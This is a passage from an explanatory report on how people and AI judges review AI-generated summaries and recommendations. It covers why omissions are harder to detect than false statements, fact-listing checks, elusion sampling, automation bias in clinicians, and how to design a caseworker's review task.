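The county can test its system on 300 carers' claims because it already knows that carers get a supplement. Daniel has a harder job when he reviews a single claim, because he has no list of what the recommendation should mention. He can check a stated income against the payslips, but if the recommendation omits a supplement, there is no statement for him to check.

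Chen, Chen and colleagues argue in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) that even a perfect judge would have this problem. Suppose Daniel could always tell whether Ruth should get an entitlement once somebody named it. He could strike out every mistake in the recommendation, but he would find a missing entitlement only if he thought of it himself. He might well notice some omissions, but to be sure there were none, he would have to check every entitlement in the regulations.

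Repeated review therefore tends to make a document more accurate but not more complete, because each reviewer removes false statements without adding what was left out.

### Three places where information gets lost

Sometimes a recommendation leaves out information because nobody collected it. If the county's form had no text box, the file would not mention Ruth's mother, and neither Daniel nor any software could learn about her from it. The county can look for such gaps before launch by checking, for each condition in the regulations, which question on the form collects the relevant fact.

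Sometimes a filter discards the information before the system reads it. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that summarises patients' notes for physicians. The tool, made by Epic, the company behind the sepsis model, could handle only 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, including its own summary. One physician complained that this left room for only two notes. Newer models can read far more at once, but someone still has to choose which documents they get.

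Sometimes the system has the information but leaves it out of the summary. Another physician pointed out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. The assessment appeared in one of the notes the tool had summarised, but not in the summary.

Each loss needs its own check. Comparing the summary with its source notes would reveal the missing transplant, but not what was in notes that never reached the tool. Someone who reads the discarded notes may find that information, but still won't learn what nobody asked the patient. Summaries need checking even though they propose no action and the law may treat them more lightly, as a later section explains. A physician who relies on an incomplete summary can make the same mistake as one who follows a bad recommendation.

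### How often summaries omit something

Ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried Epic's tool in August and September 2024 and commented on 147 of its summaries. Kahl and colleagues counted 46 comments about missing information, 5 about false or invented information, and 71 positive comments.

These are counts of comments, so they don't show how many errors the summaries contained. The physicians could report an omission only if they noticed it, which required knowing the missing information about the patient, so the true number of omissions may well be higher. The tool also used the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models omit things.

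Other studies find a smaller gap between the two kinds of error. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits, in which 47% of the summaries omitted something and 42% contained invented content (hallucinations). That evaluation, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, lists errors that a reader could check against the original note, such as a positive result for an examination that was negative. In 15 cases the model had filled in redacted parts of the note, which would rarely happen with an ordinary hospital record.

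AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, also seem to omit more than they invent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three human audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. In a related audit of three commercial scribes by the same team, a panel of AI models verified an omission in 87 of 565 notes (about 15%). *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that error counts varied considerably between products and that none produced perfect summaries.

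An audit's result depends at least as much on the counting method as on the product. When Fox and colleagues changed the instructions for reviewing the same kind of notes, the share of notes with something worth reporting rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A concise note can properly leave out most of a conversation, so an omission rate means little unless the auditor says which facts the note should have contained. A hospital can't compare one vendor's 15% with another's 50% until it knows that both used the same standard.

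### Asking an AI judge what is missing

Checking every note against the recording would take longer than writing the note by hand. Many companies therefore use an AI judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such tools, tested whether these judges can detect omissions.

The researchers first needed notes with a known gap. They couldn't use clinicians' own notes as the correct versions, because all 98 that they checked differed from the transcript in some important way. Instead, they used AI models to list the facts in each transcript, correct the note to match, and then make a flawed copy. Of the 500 resulting pairs, 298 had a flawed copy that lacked one fact, and 202 had one with a fact added or altered. Attempts to delete every trace of a fact failed 44% of the time, mostly because the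 fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

The eight basic designs of AI judge came from three choices. The judge checked the note either for accuracy alone or for both accuracy and completeness. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once or asked it eight times and combined the answers.

They then measured how often a judge rated the flawed copy below the clean one, counting ties as half, so that guessing would score 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, where the weakest design did no better than guessing.

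In real use, there is only one note, with no complete copy to compare it with. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One of the yes-or-no designs flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32.1% of complete notes.

Better instructions helped only a little. The prompt for the company's own judge included a line stating that omissions were not errors. With that line, the judge flagged 16.4% of notes with an omission. Deleting the line lowered the share to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of complete notes. The researchers also had a program rewrite the judges' prompts, but under the same settings none of the gains carried over to new notes.

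The main results come from one model that was not allowed to reason before answering. In a smaller test, letting it reason raised one design's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but the score on added and altered facts also rose, so the gap remained. A judge built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.68 on omissions and 0.96 on other errors. It flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and 2% of complete notes, much better than the original model did with the same prompt. Newer models may do better, so a hospital should test the judge it plans to use.

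Part of the explanation may be that language models process a text by identifying which pieces of it bear on a question, and a gap isn't a piece of text. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models found omissions much more easily once the researchers had put a visible marker in each gap, though adding markers requires knowing where the gaps are.

### Listing the facts first

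The fix that worked best was to have a model list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then check whether the note contains each one. This replaces "Is anything missing?" with specific questions that the judge can answer by looking at the note, such as "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?"

Fox and colleagues tested two versions. The first works in separate steps. It lists about 39 facts per note, removes weak or duplicate ones, grades the rest by importance and checks each against the note. If any critical fact is missing, it flags the note. The second is a single long prompt, written by the automatic optimiser, that tells a model to list and check the facts itself. The model scores the note from 0 to 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

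| | Chain of steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact | A score below 10 |

The list alone accounts for only about a third of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, the result was 0.79. An overall score hides an omission because leaving out one of 38 facts reduces coverage by less than three percentage points, even if that fact is a dangerous allergy.

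Both versions still miss most omissions. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes, 150 of which omit something, and the benchmark's rates apply. The chain of steps flags 37 of the 150 and 23 of the other 850. About 60% of its flags are right, so they are worth reading. But 113 of the 940 unflagged notes also omit something. That is 12%, compared with 15% of all the notes, so the lack of a flag is very weak evidence that a note is complete.

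The rates didn't carry over to real notes either. Fox and colleagues ran the single prompt on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes. It flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of the notes in which the earlier audit had found nothing wrong. Some of the flags in the second group were probably right, because the audit could have missed some omissions. After the researchers reset the threshold for these notes, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2% of the two groups. A hospital would have to set its own threshold the same way, using notes it has already checked.

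The method is weakest when a fact appears twice and only one mention is missing. For example, a note might list a penicillin allergy under "allergies" and mention it again in the treatment plan. If the first mention is missing, the note still contains the fact, but a nurse who looks only under "allergies" won't see it. Of the 57 such notes in the benchmark, the chain of steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

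Checking a list of true facts also does little to expose false ones, because a recommendation can include every fact on the list and still contain an invented diagnosis. A hospital that uses the chain of steps needs a second judge to check for errors of commission.

### Answer keys with missing answers

Chen and colleagues found the same weakness outside medicine. They gave language models an answer key listing the words that can have a certain meaning, after either adding two wrong words or removing two right ones. Two small models found 71% and 86% of the wrong words but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones.

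A larger model found 37.5% of the missing words, but mostly because it suggested so many. When a key was already complete, it proposed more than five extra words on average. (A few of these may have been valid, since the dictionary behind the keys doesn't contain every synonym.)

The researchers also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 an easier task. The key now listed the words that followed a simple rule, such as having a double letter, and the model could see all 15 candidates. It spotted 94% of the planted additions and 64% of the planted omissions, but it also removed words from 64% of the correct keys and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the 9 could be due to chance. A test of how well a reviewer finds omissions therefore needs to include some complete documents, because otherwise a reviewer who always says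 "something is missing" would get a perfect score.

On this easier task, a small model scored 0.26 out of 1 when it had to list all the words that followed the rule. It scored 0.999 when it wrote the rule as a short program and a computer ran the program on every word. GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.67 to 0.98 when it was allowed to reason before listing the words.

The regulations define who qualifies for the carer's supplement, so the county can use ordinary code to check that condition on every claim instead of asking a model whether Ruth's recommendation has left anything out. This works for any entitlement that depends on a clear condition, but it doesn't help a physician who wants to know which of a patient's 500 recorded complaints matters today.

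### Whether people do better

The limited evidence on human reviewers suggests that they often miss both omissions and objective errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

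This result may not contradict the idea that omissions are harder to see, because the physicians didn't have the source document, so a false statement may have been nearly as hard to check as a missing one. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who did have the source found 50.4% of omissions. Radiologists looking for missing words in reports found 61.8% on average, with individual results from 42% to 92%, though a missing word often leaves a broken sentence, which makes it easier to notice. The tasks differ too much to compare these results fairly with those of the AI judges.

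The figures do show that adding a physician doesn't make an AI judge safe. If the judge flags 25% of the notes with an omission, and a physician independently catches 30% of the omissions it missed, about 52% still get through. (Planting errors can also be a way to monitor reviewers routinely, which a later section covers.)

### Learning from past summaries

A list of facts can be too long to be useful if nobody knows which ones matter. OmitEHR, a system from Stanford, learns which facts matter from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. Lin and colleagues took notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, 2.9 million sentences in all, and had a language model mark which sentences the clinician's final summary reflected. They then trained a smaller model to predict those marks for new patients.

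When an AI summarizes a patient's notes, OmitEHR ranks all the sentences in the notes by importance and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks whether the summary covers each one. Sentences missing from the summary are listed as candidate omissions, with the most important first. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary. Having a language model judge the importance of every sentence costs about six times as much.

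For each of 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates from OmitEHR and the top ten from a system that used a language model to judge importance. They did not know which system had produced which candidates. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of OmitEHR's ten candidates and 3.3 of the other system's. Both clinicians confirmed 2.8 of OmitEHR's and 0.7 of the other system's.

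That is a clear advantage, but the test was small and included no decoys (candidates that were definitely not omissions), so nobody can tell how readily the clinicians said yes. They also saw a short AI-written explanation of each candidate, which may have influenced them.

The more serious objection is that OmitEHR will overlook what the clinicians it learned from overlooked. If they rarely mentioned that a patient was caring for a relative, the model will learn to rank such sentences low. Clinicians do leave facts out. In one of the two public collections that Fox and colleagues checked, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies in clinicians' notes. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* found that reviewers preferred the AI's summary in 25 of 70 simulated cases, partly because it left out less. One physician in Kahl's study suspected a bias against symptoms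 that affect women after a summary left out a severe premenstrual disorder for which the patient's medication had changed.

The clinicians' review doesn't resolve this objection, because they saw only what OmitEHR had picked out. To find what it had missed, they would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. On a larger set of admissions, the top 100 sentences included about half of those marked important in the training labels. The share was higher for facts stated directly in the clinician's summary, at 78.5% for a version trained to find them.

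If a county trained such a model on old summaries in which its caseworkers had overlooked the carer's supplement, the model might learn to overlook it too. The county could add a fixed list from the regulations to the model's suggestions, so that at least the known entitlements are included even if caseworkers used to overlook them.

### Sampling the discard pile

In a big lawsuit, a company may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection too large to read, so software sorts the documents first. To estimate how many relevant documents the software discarded, lawyers can run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discards.

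Suppose the software discards 80,000 documents. Lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 of them and find 6 that are relevant. That is 0.4%, so the discard pile probably contains about 320 relevant documents. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 6 relevant documents, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 120 to 700.

To judge whether 320 is a lot, the lawyers need to know how many relevant documents the software found. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. If the software found 15,000, then

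recall = 15,000 / (15,000 + 320) ≈ 98%

and across the 95% range it would be between about 95.5% and 99%. But if the software had found only 300 relevant documents, the same sample would put recall at 300 / 620, or 48%. A vendor who reports only that "99.6% of discarded documents were irrelevant" could be describing either search.

The estimate also depends on the people who read the sample. If they recognise only three in four relevant documents, the sample contained about 8 rather than the 6 they found, and the software missed about 430. Reading more documents narrows the range. With 24 relevant documents in a sample of 6,000, the estimate would still be 320, but the range would be roughly 200 to 480. Sampling the pile cannot detect relevant messages on a phone if nobody collected them.

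Even 98% recall may not be enough, because recall counts every document equally. A manufacturer might say it first learned of a dangerous fault in June, when an engineer had reported it by email in April. Most of the 15,000 documents may be invoices and meeting invitations, but that one email would decide the case. If the email is in the discard pile, a sample of 1,500 documents has less than a 2% chance of including it.

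The email may also be more likely than an average document to end up in the discard pile. If the engineer wrote only "it's happening again", the message contains none of the words that normally mark a document as relevant. The broken leg that Meehl's formula left out likewise mattered because it was unusual. After the elusion test, the lawyers should therefore search the discard pile for specific documents, such as messages from the engineers who worked on the part or replies to emails they already know are important.

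The county can run the same test on text-box notes that its software ignores. If it has 2,000 notes and 12 of a random 300 mention caring for a relative, there are probably about 80 such claimants in total, with a range of roughly 40 to 140. Reading all 2,000 at a minute each would take 33 hours and cost about $1,500 in staff time, which is little compared with 80 missing supplements.

### How many candidates a person should read

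A summary is useful because it leaves things out. In Kahl and colleagues' study, physicians complained about missing information 46 times, irrelevant information 17 times, and excessive length 6 times. Making every summary longer would have addressed some of these complaints but made others worse.

An organisation can keep the summary short and show a separate list of possible omissions. It then has to decide how long that list should be. The review of OmitEHR shows what a reader gets for the effort:

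| Candidates read per summary | Share confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed omissions found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 61.3% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 64.0% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 56.4% | 5.6 |

The second five candidates still included 2.4 confirmed omissions, compared with 3.2 in the first five. But if each candidate takes 30 seconds to check, ten take five minutes. Kahl and colleagues cite research that clinicians spend a little over five minutes reviewing a patient's whole chart, so checking ten could take up all the time the summary was supposed to save. Checking only the first five would take half as long and find more than half of the omissions that checking all ten would.

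Returns can fall much faster than this. Fox and colleagues tried flagging notes that lacked a secondary fact as well as those that lacked a critical one. Detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but false alarms rose from 2.7% to 35.7%. In the hospital with 1,000 notes, this would raise the number of flags from 60 to 392. Only about 52 of the 332 extra flags, or roughly one in six, would be correct.

Whether one real omission in six candidates is good enough depends on how much harm the omission could cause and on who is reading. A physician should probably check six candidates to find one missing drug allergy, but not to find one missing childhood illness. The tool in Kahl's study used the same prompt for emergency physicians and primary care physicians, who need different information from a chart. Even the two clinicians who reviewed OmitEHR's candidates disagreed about 70 of the 250. A hospital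 should let each department decide how many candidates are worth checking to find one real omission, and should track how many candidates its physicians accept.

Some facts matter so often that they should always be on the list. A hospital can give every summary a line for allergies, and the county can give every recommendation a line for caring responsibilities. If Ruth's screen had said "Cares for a disabled relative: unknown", Daniel would have known what to check.

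## Designing the reviewer's task

A line on the screen about caring responsibilities helps Ruth only if Daniel has time to phone her and is free to disagree with the system's recommendation. The county decides both, as well as what Daniel sees and in what order.

### What reviewers add on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI than today's language models. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. That shortfall had a Hedges' g of −0.23, meaning the average scores differed by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a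 loss of about 2 points.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers gave people the same screen for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When people sorted hotel reviews into real and fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. When they identified birds in photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

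The county's system is right on 94% of claims, and its caseworkers, working alone, are right on 90%, so asking them to review every claim seems similar to the hotel review case. But the system is right on only 70% of claims with irregular pay, where the caseworkers are probably better. Daniel can also phone Ruth, an advantage these percentages don't include.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data probably contain some mistakes. Still, the result agrees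 with the earlier one, although the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

Whether a study looks encouraging depends a lot on what it compares. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that 121 of 140 evaluations favoured teams of people and AI over people alone, but some evaluations counted speed or user acceptance as a success. A hospital that wants to know whether a doctor should check the AI's answers also needs to know how well the AI does alone.

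### Judging before seeing the recommendation

People tend to give too much weight to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If Daniel works out that Ruth's income is $1,733 before he sees the system's recommendation of $1,900, he has a reason to look for the cause of the difference.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested how the order of judgement affected 70 US physicians diagnosing written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other answered first, using ordinary medical resources, and then gave the AI both the case and their answers. This second group scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards, while the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%.

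The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. However, the AI-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect a patient. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who saw its advice early may have done better because they used more of that good advice. The trial didn't plant errors in the advice, so it can't show which order protects better against a wrong recommendation. That protection is the main reason to have people judge a case before seeing the AI's advice.

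The trial shows some drawbacks of answering first. Six of the 43 participants who were supposed to do so didn't always follow the procedure. For example, some pasted in the case without their own answers. Those who did follow it took 92 seconds longer per case than the AI-first group, or about 15%.

The AI also copied the physicians, although its instructions told it to analyse the case before considering their answers. In a sample of cases where it had seen those answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. A physician could easily mistake this copying for a second opinion. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the AI left out the promised comparison of the two analyses in 10% of the cases where the physician went first. The county can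 avoid the copying by having its system finish the recommendation before Daniel types anything.

Even a physician who has committed to an answer may abandon it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians who work in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, an AI assistant that searches guidelines and textbooks and shows the passages it used. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts in the study imply this breakdown:

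| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where only the physician was right, and still finished with a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 where only CORA was right.

The final answer was right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, a catch rate of 34%. Nearly half of CORA's errors were on questions that the physician had also got wrong, and none of those ended with the right answer. Having Daniel judge first can likewise preserve what he knows, but it can't help if he doesn't know how the regulations treat back pay.

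The physicians also gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. Copying CORA every time would have produced the right answer in 87.5% of decisions, more than the physicians achieved with its help. These were exam questions, though, and a real patient can tell a physician things that CORA doesn't know. Nobody in the study reconsidered an answer without seeing CORA's, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

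Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, a step built into the task that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. Other versions make people wait for the recommendation or request it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard found that such steps reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. People who enjoy hard thinking also benefited more than others.

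A county that ignores those ratings may lose the benefit as well as the goodwill. If Daniel has to enter an income figure before he can see the system's, he can just type "1,800" and move on. He is more likely to do that if he has to enter one for every claim, including the hundreds where the answer is obvious. At three minutes a claim, the extra step would also take 90 minutes of staff time an hour if the county required it for all 30 incoming claims, but only 13.5 minutes if the county limited it to the 4.5 with irregular pay.

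### Evidence, citations and explanations

Chanda and colleagues used two measures to show how the passages CORA cited might affect the physicians. The first is how often physicians adopted CORA's answer when they were wrong and CORA was right. The second is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and CORA was wrong. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both, while one who always copied CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The physicians scored about 64% and 65%, so they weren't following CORA blindly.

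The picture changes when the decisions are split by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. If two more physicians had resisted a wrong answer that seemed to have support, the rate would have been 43% instead of 35%. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. The difference is probably large, but its size is very uncertain.

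The study also doesn't show that the passages caused the physicians to give in, because it didn't randomly assign good and bad citations to the answers. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Some questions may also have had a plausible wrong answer, which could have led both CORA and the physician to err and made a passage look relevant. Chanda and colleagues told the physicians to rate the passages regardless of whether they thought the answer was right, but that may be hard to do. An experiment would have to attach different passages to the same answers and compare what physicians do.

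The citations contained useful information, so ignoring them isn't the solution. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one passage, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Trusting a supported answer was therefore sensible on average. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. A regulation that sets the income limit at $1,800 is relevant to Ruth's claim, but it doesn't show that her back pay counts towards this month's income.

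Explanations can have a similar effect. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. They also mention work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors. (Whether an explanation reflects how the model works is a separate problem, covered in the section on inspection.)

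Vaccaro and colleagues' first pooled analysis found no significant effect of explanations or confidence scores, but in their second, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. If explanations mostly make people follow the AI, they would raise average accuracy when the AI is better than its users and make its errors harder to catch. This would fit both the second analysis and the experiments with wrong advice, but neither analysis tested this possibility directly.

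Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer another reason for the mixed results. They re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, people who saw explanations did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.31). With it, they tended to do better than both (g = 0.3), although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. People can't learn which explanations to trust if they never find out which answers were wrong. None of the experiments varied the feedback, however, so other differences between them may account for the result.

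A screen can show how reliable the system is instead of explaining each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of this idea with physicians using ChatGPT. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry of the same title, the physicians see the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Since they see both together, the trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the colours. A reassuring colour on a wrong answer could also make physicians more likely to accept it.

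### Why some experiments find much more harm

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks. The researchers wrote suggested ratings and presented them as coming from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

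Correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists, so the drop may overstate how much wrong suggestions hurt their performance compared with working alone. Even so, most of them found it hard to resist a wrong suggestion. Two pathology studies from 2026 look far more reassuring.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a certain genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone followed it to the correct side.

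It would be a mistake to compare this 7% with the radiologists' results. It is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The share of all cases in which a system turns a right answer into a wrong one is

e · r · s

where e is the system's error rate, r is the share of its errors on which the reviewer would have been right alone, and s is the share of those on which the reviewer gives in. For CORA, this is 0.125 × 0.52 × 0.35, or about 2.3%. The same study could therefore report that physicians gave up a right answer in 2% of all decisions, in 35% of those where only they were right, or in 65% of those where CORA's wrong answer also seemed to have support.

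The system's error rate explains part of the difference between the studies. If CORA had been wrong 30% of the time, like the suggestions shown to the radiologists, and the physicians had behaved as they did, the 2.3% would have been about 5.5%. The physicians might have grown more suspicious if they had noticed the errors. But the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them a reason to trust the rest.

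The 25% threshold in the tumour study also hides some of the AI's influence. On average, the experts' final estimates fell about halfway between their own earlier estimate and the AI's. Suppose the true figure is 20%, an expert first estimates 18% and the AI proposes 30%. Moving halfway gives 24%, which is less accurate than the first estimate but still below the threshold, so it doesn't count as harm. The experts' average error was smaller with AI, which shows that moving towards its estimate often helped.

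The other study, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. With AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and the median time per diagnosis fell by 18.3%. Over 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, that is about 450 more correct diagnoses. The AI could have corrected 500 diagnoses and made 50 correct ones wrong, or corrected 800 and made 350 wrong, and a hospital would want to know which. The pathologists also agreed with each other more often with AI, which would happen whether it led them to the right answer or led several of them to the same wrong one.

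Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it marks a particular spot that a person can quickly check. A full diagnosis is harder to check because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. For example, a recommendation that Ruth's claim "appears doubtful" gives Daniel nothing definite to test.

Marking spots may lead people to look less carefully where there are no marks. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cases where the AI missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had included far more AI errors than usual, so the size of the drop may differ in routine screening. Still, the result is a good reason not to let highlighted evidence replace the full file.

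### How much time to allow

Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathology experts only ten seconds per image for half of the images. Wrong AI estimates led the experts to cross the 25% line equally often with and without the time limit, in 19 of 280 assessments each. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 points without it. The experts also moved further towards the AI's estimates overall when their time was limited.

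Most reviewers feel time pressure from the number of cases waiting rather than from a countdown. The evidence on workload is less clear. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) found no statistically significant link between workload and how much an AI assistant helped physicians, but its results do not rule out that the assistant helped much less when workload was high.

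The county should therefore time reviewers on realistic claims, including some with wrong recommendations, before it sets a target. An average taken mostly from claims with correct recommendations will be too short for reviewing the wrong ones. If 19 claims take 10 minutes each and the twentieth needs a 40-minute phone call, the average is 11.5 minutes, and a caseworker who must finish every claim in that time can't make the call.

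### Choosing the reviewers

Experience helps, but not reliably enough to be the only protection. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports better results for very experienced readers, in a study where nine readers examined brain scans. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both with and without AI. Experts may find it easier to dismiss a false mark on a blood vessel than a wrong rating on a scale of suspicion, though with only nine readers, the results depend heavily on the individuals.

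Teaching people about AI doesn't fully protect them from automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. As Sánchez reports, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group's model advice contained a serious, deliberate error in half the written cases, while the other group got the model's ordinary advice. The physicians could choose whether to consult the model. Those exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

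A reviewer's confidence is a poor measure of how well the review is working. The pathology experts were more confident with AI than without it, and those who felt more confident using it relied on it more. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) examined why trainee radiologists changed their ratings after seeing AI output. Sometimes the output showed them something they had missed. But when only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

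The county should choose people who do well on the particular claims they will review, because Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people did well on the task at hand. A caseworker with 20 years of experience in pension claims may know less about irregular wages than someone who spent two years in a payroll office. The county can test candidates on 50 old claims with irregular pay, without showing them a recommendation. If they are right on 90% and the system on 70%, they have something to add. Reviewers also need to learn the outcomes of the claims they decided, or they may repeat the same mistake for years.

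### Adding a second person

A second reviewer helps most when they decide without seeing the first one's conclusion, because people defer to other people as well as to machines. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it supposedly came from a human expert or an AI. If Daniel's colleague Leila opens a file marked "checked by Daniel", she has to resist his conclusion as well as the system's recommendation.

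Suppose Daniel and Leila each catch 40% of wrong recommendations. If their chances of catching an error are independent, Leila catches 40% of the 60% that Daniel missed, and together they catch 64%. If they both missed the same training session on back pay, she may catch none of the errors he missed on those claims. And if she only glances at files that Daniel has approved, the county pays for a second review that adds little.

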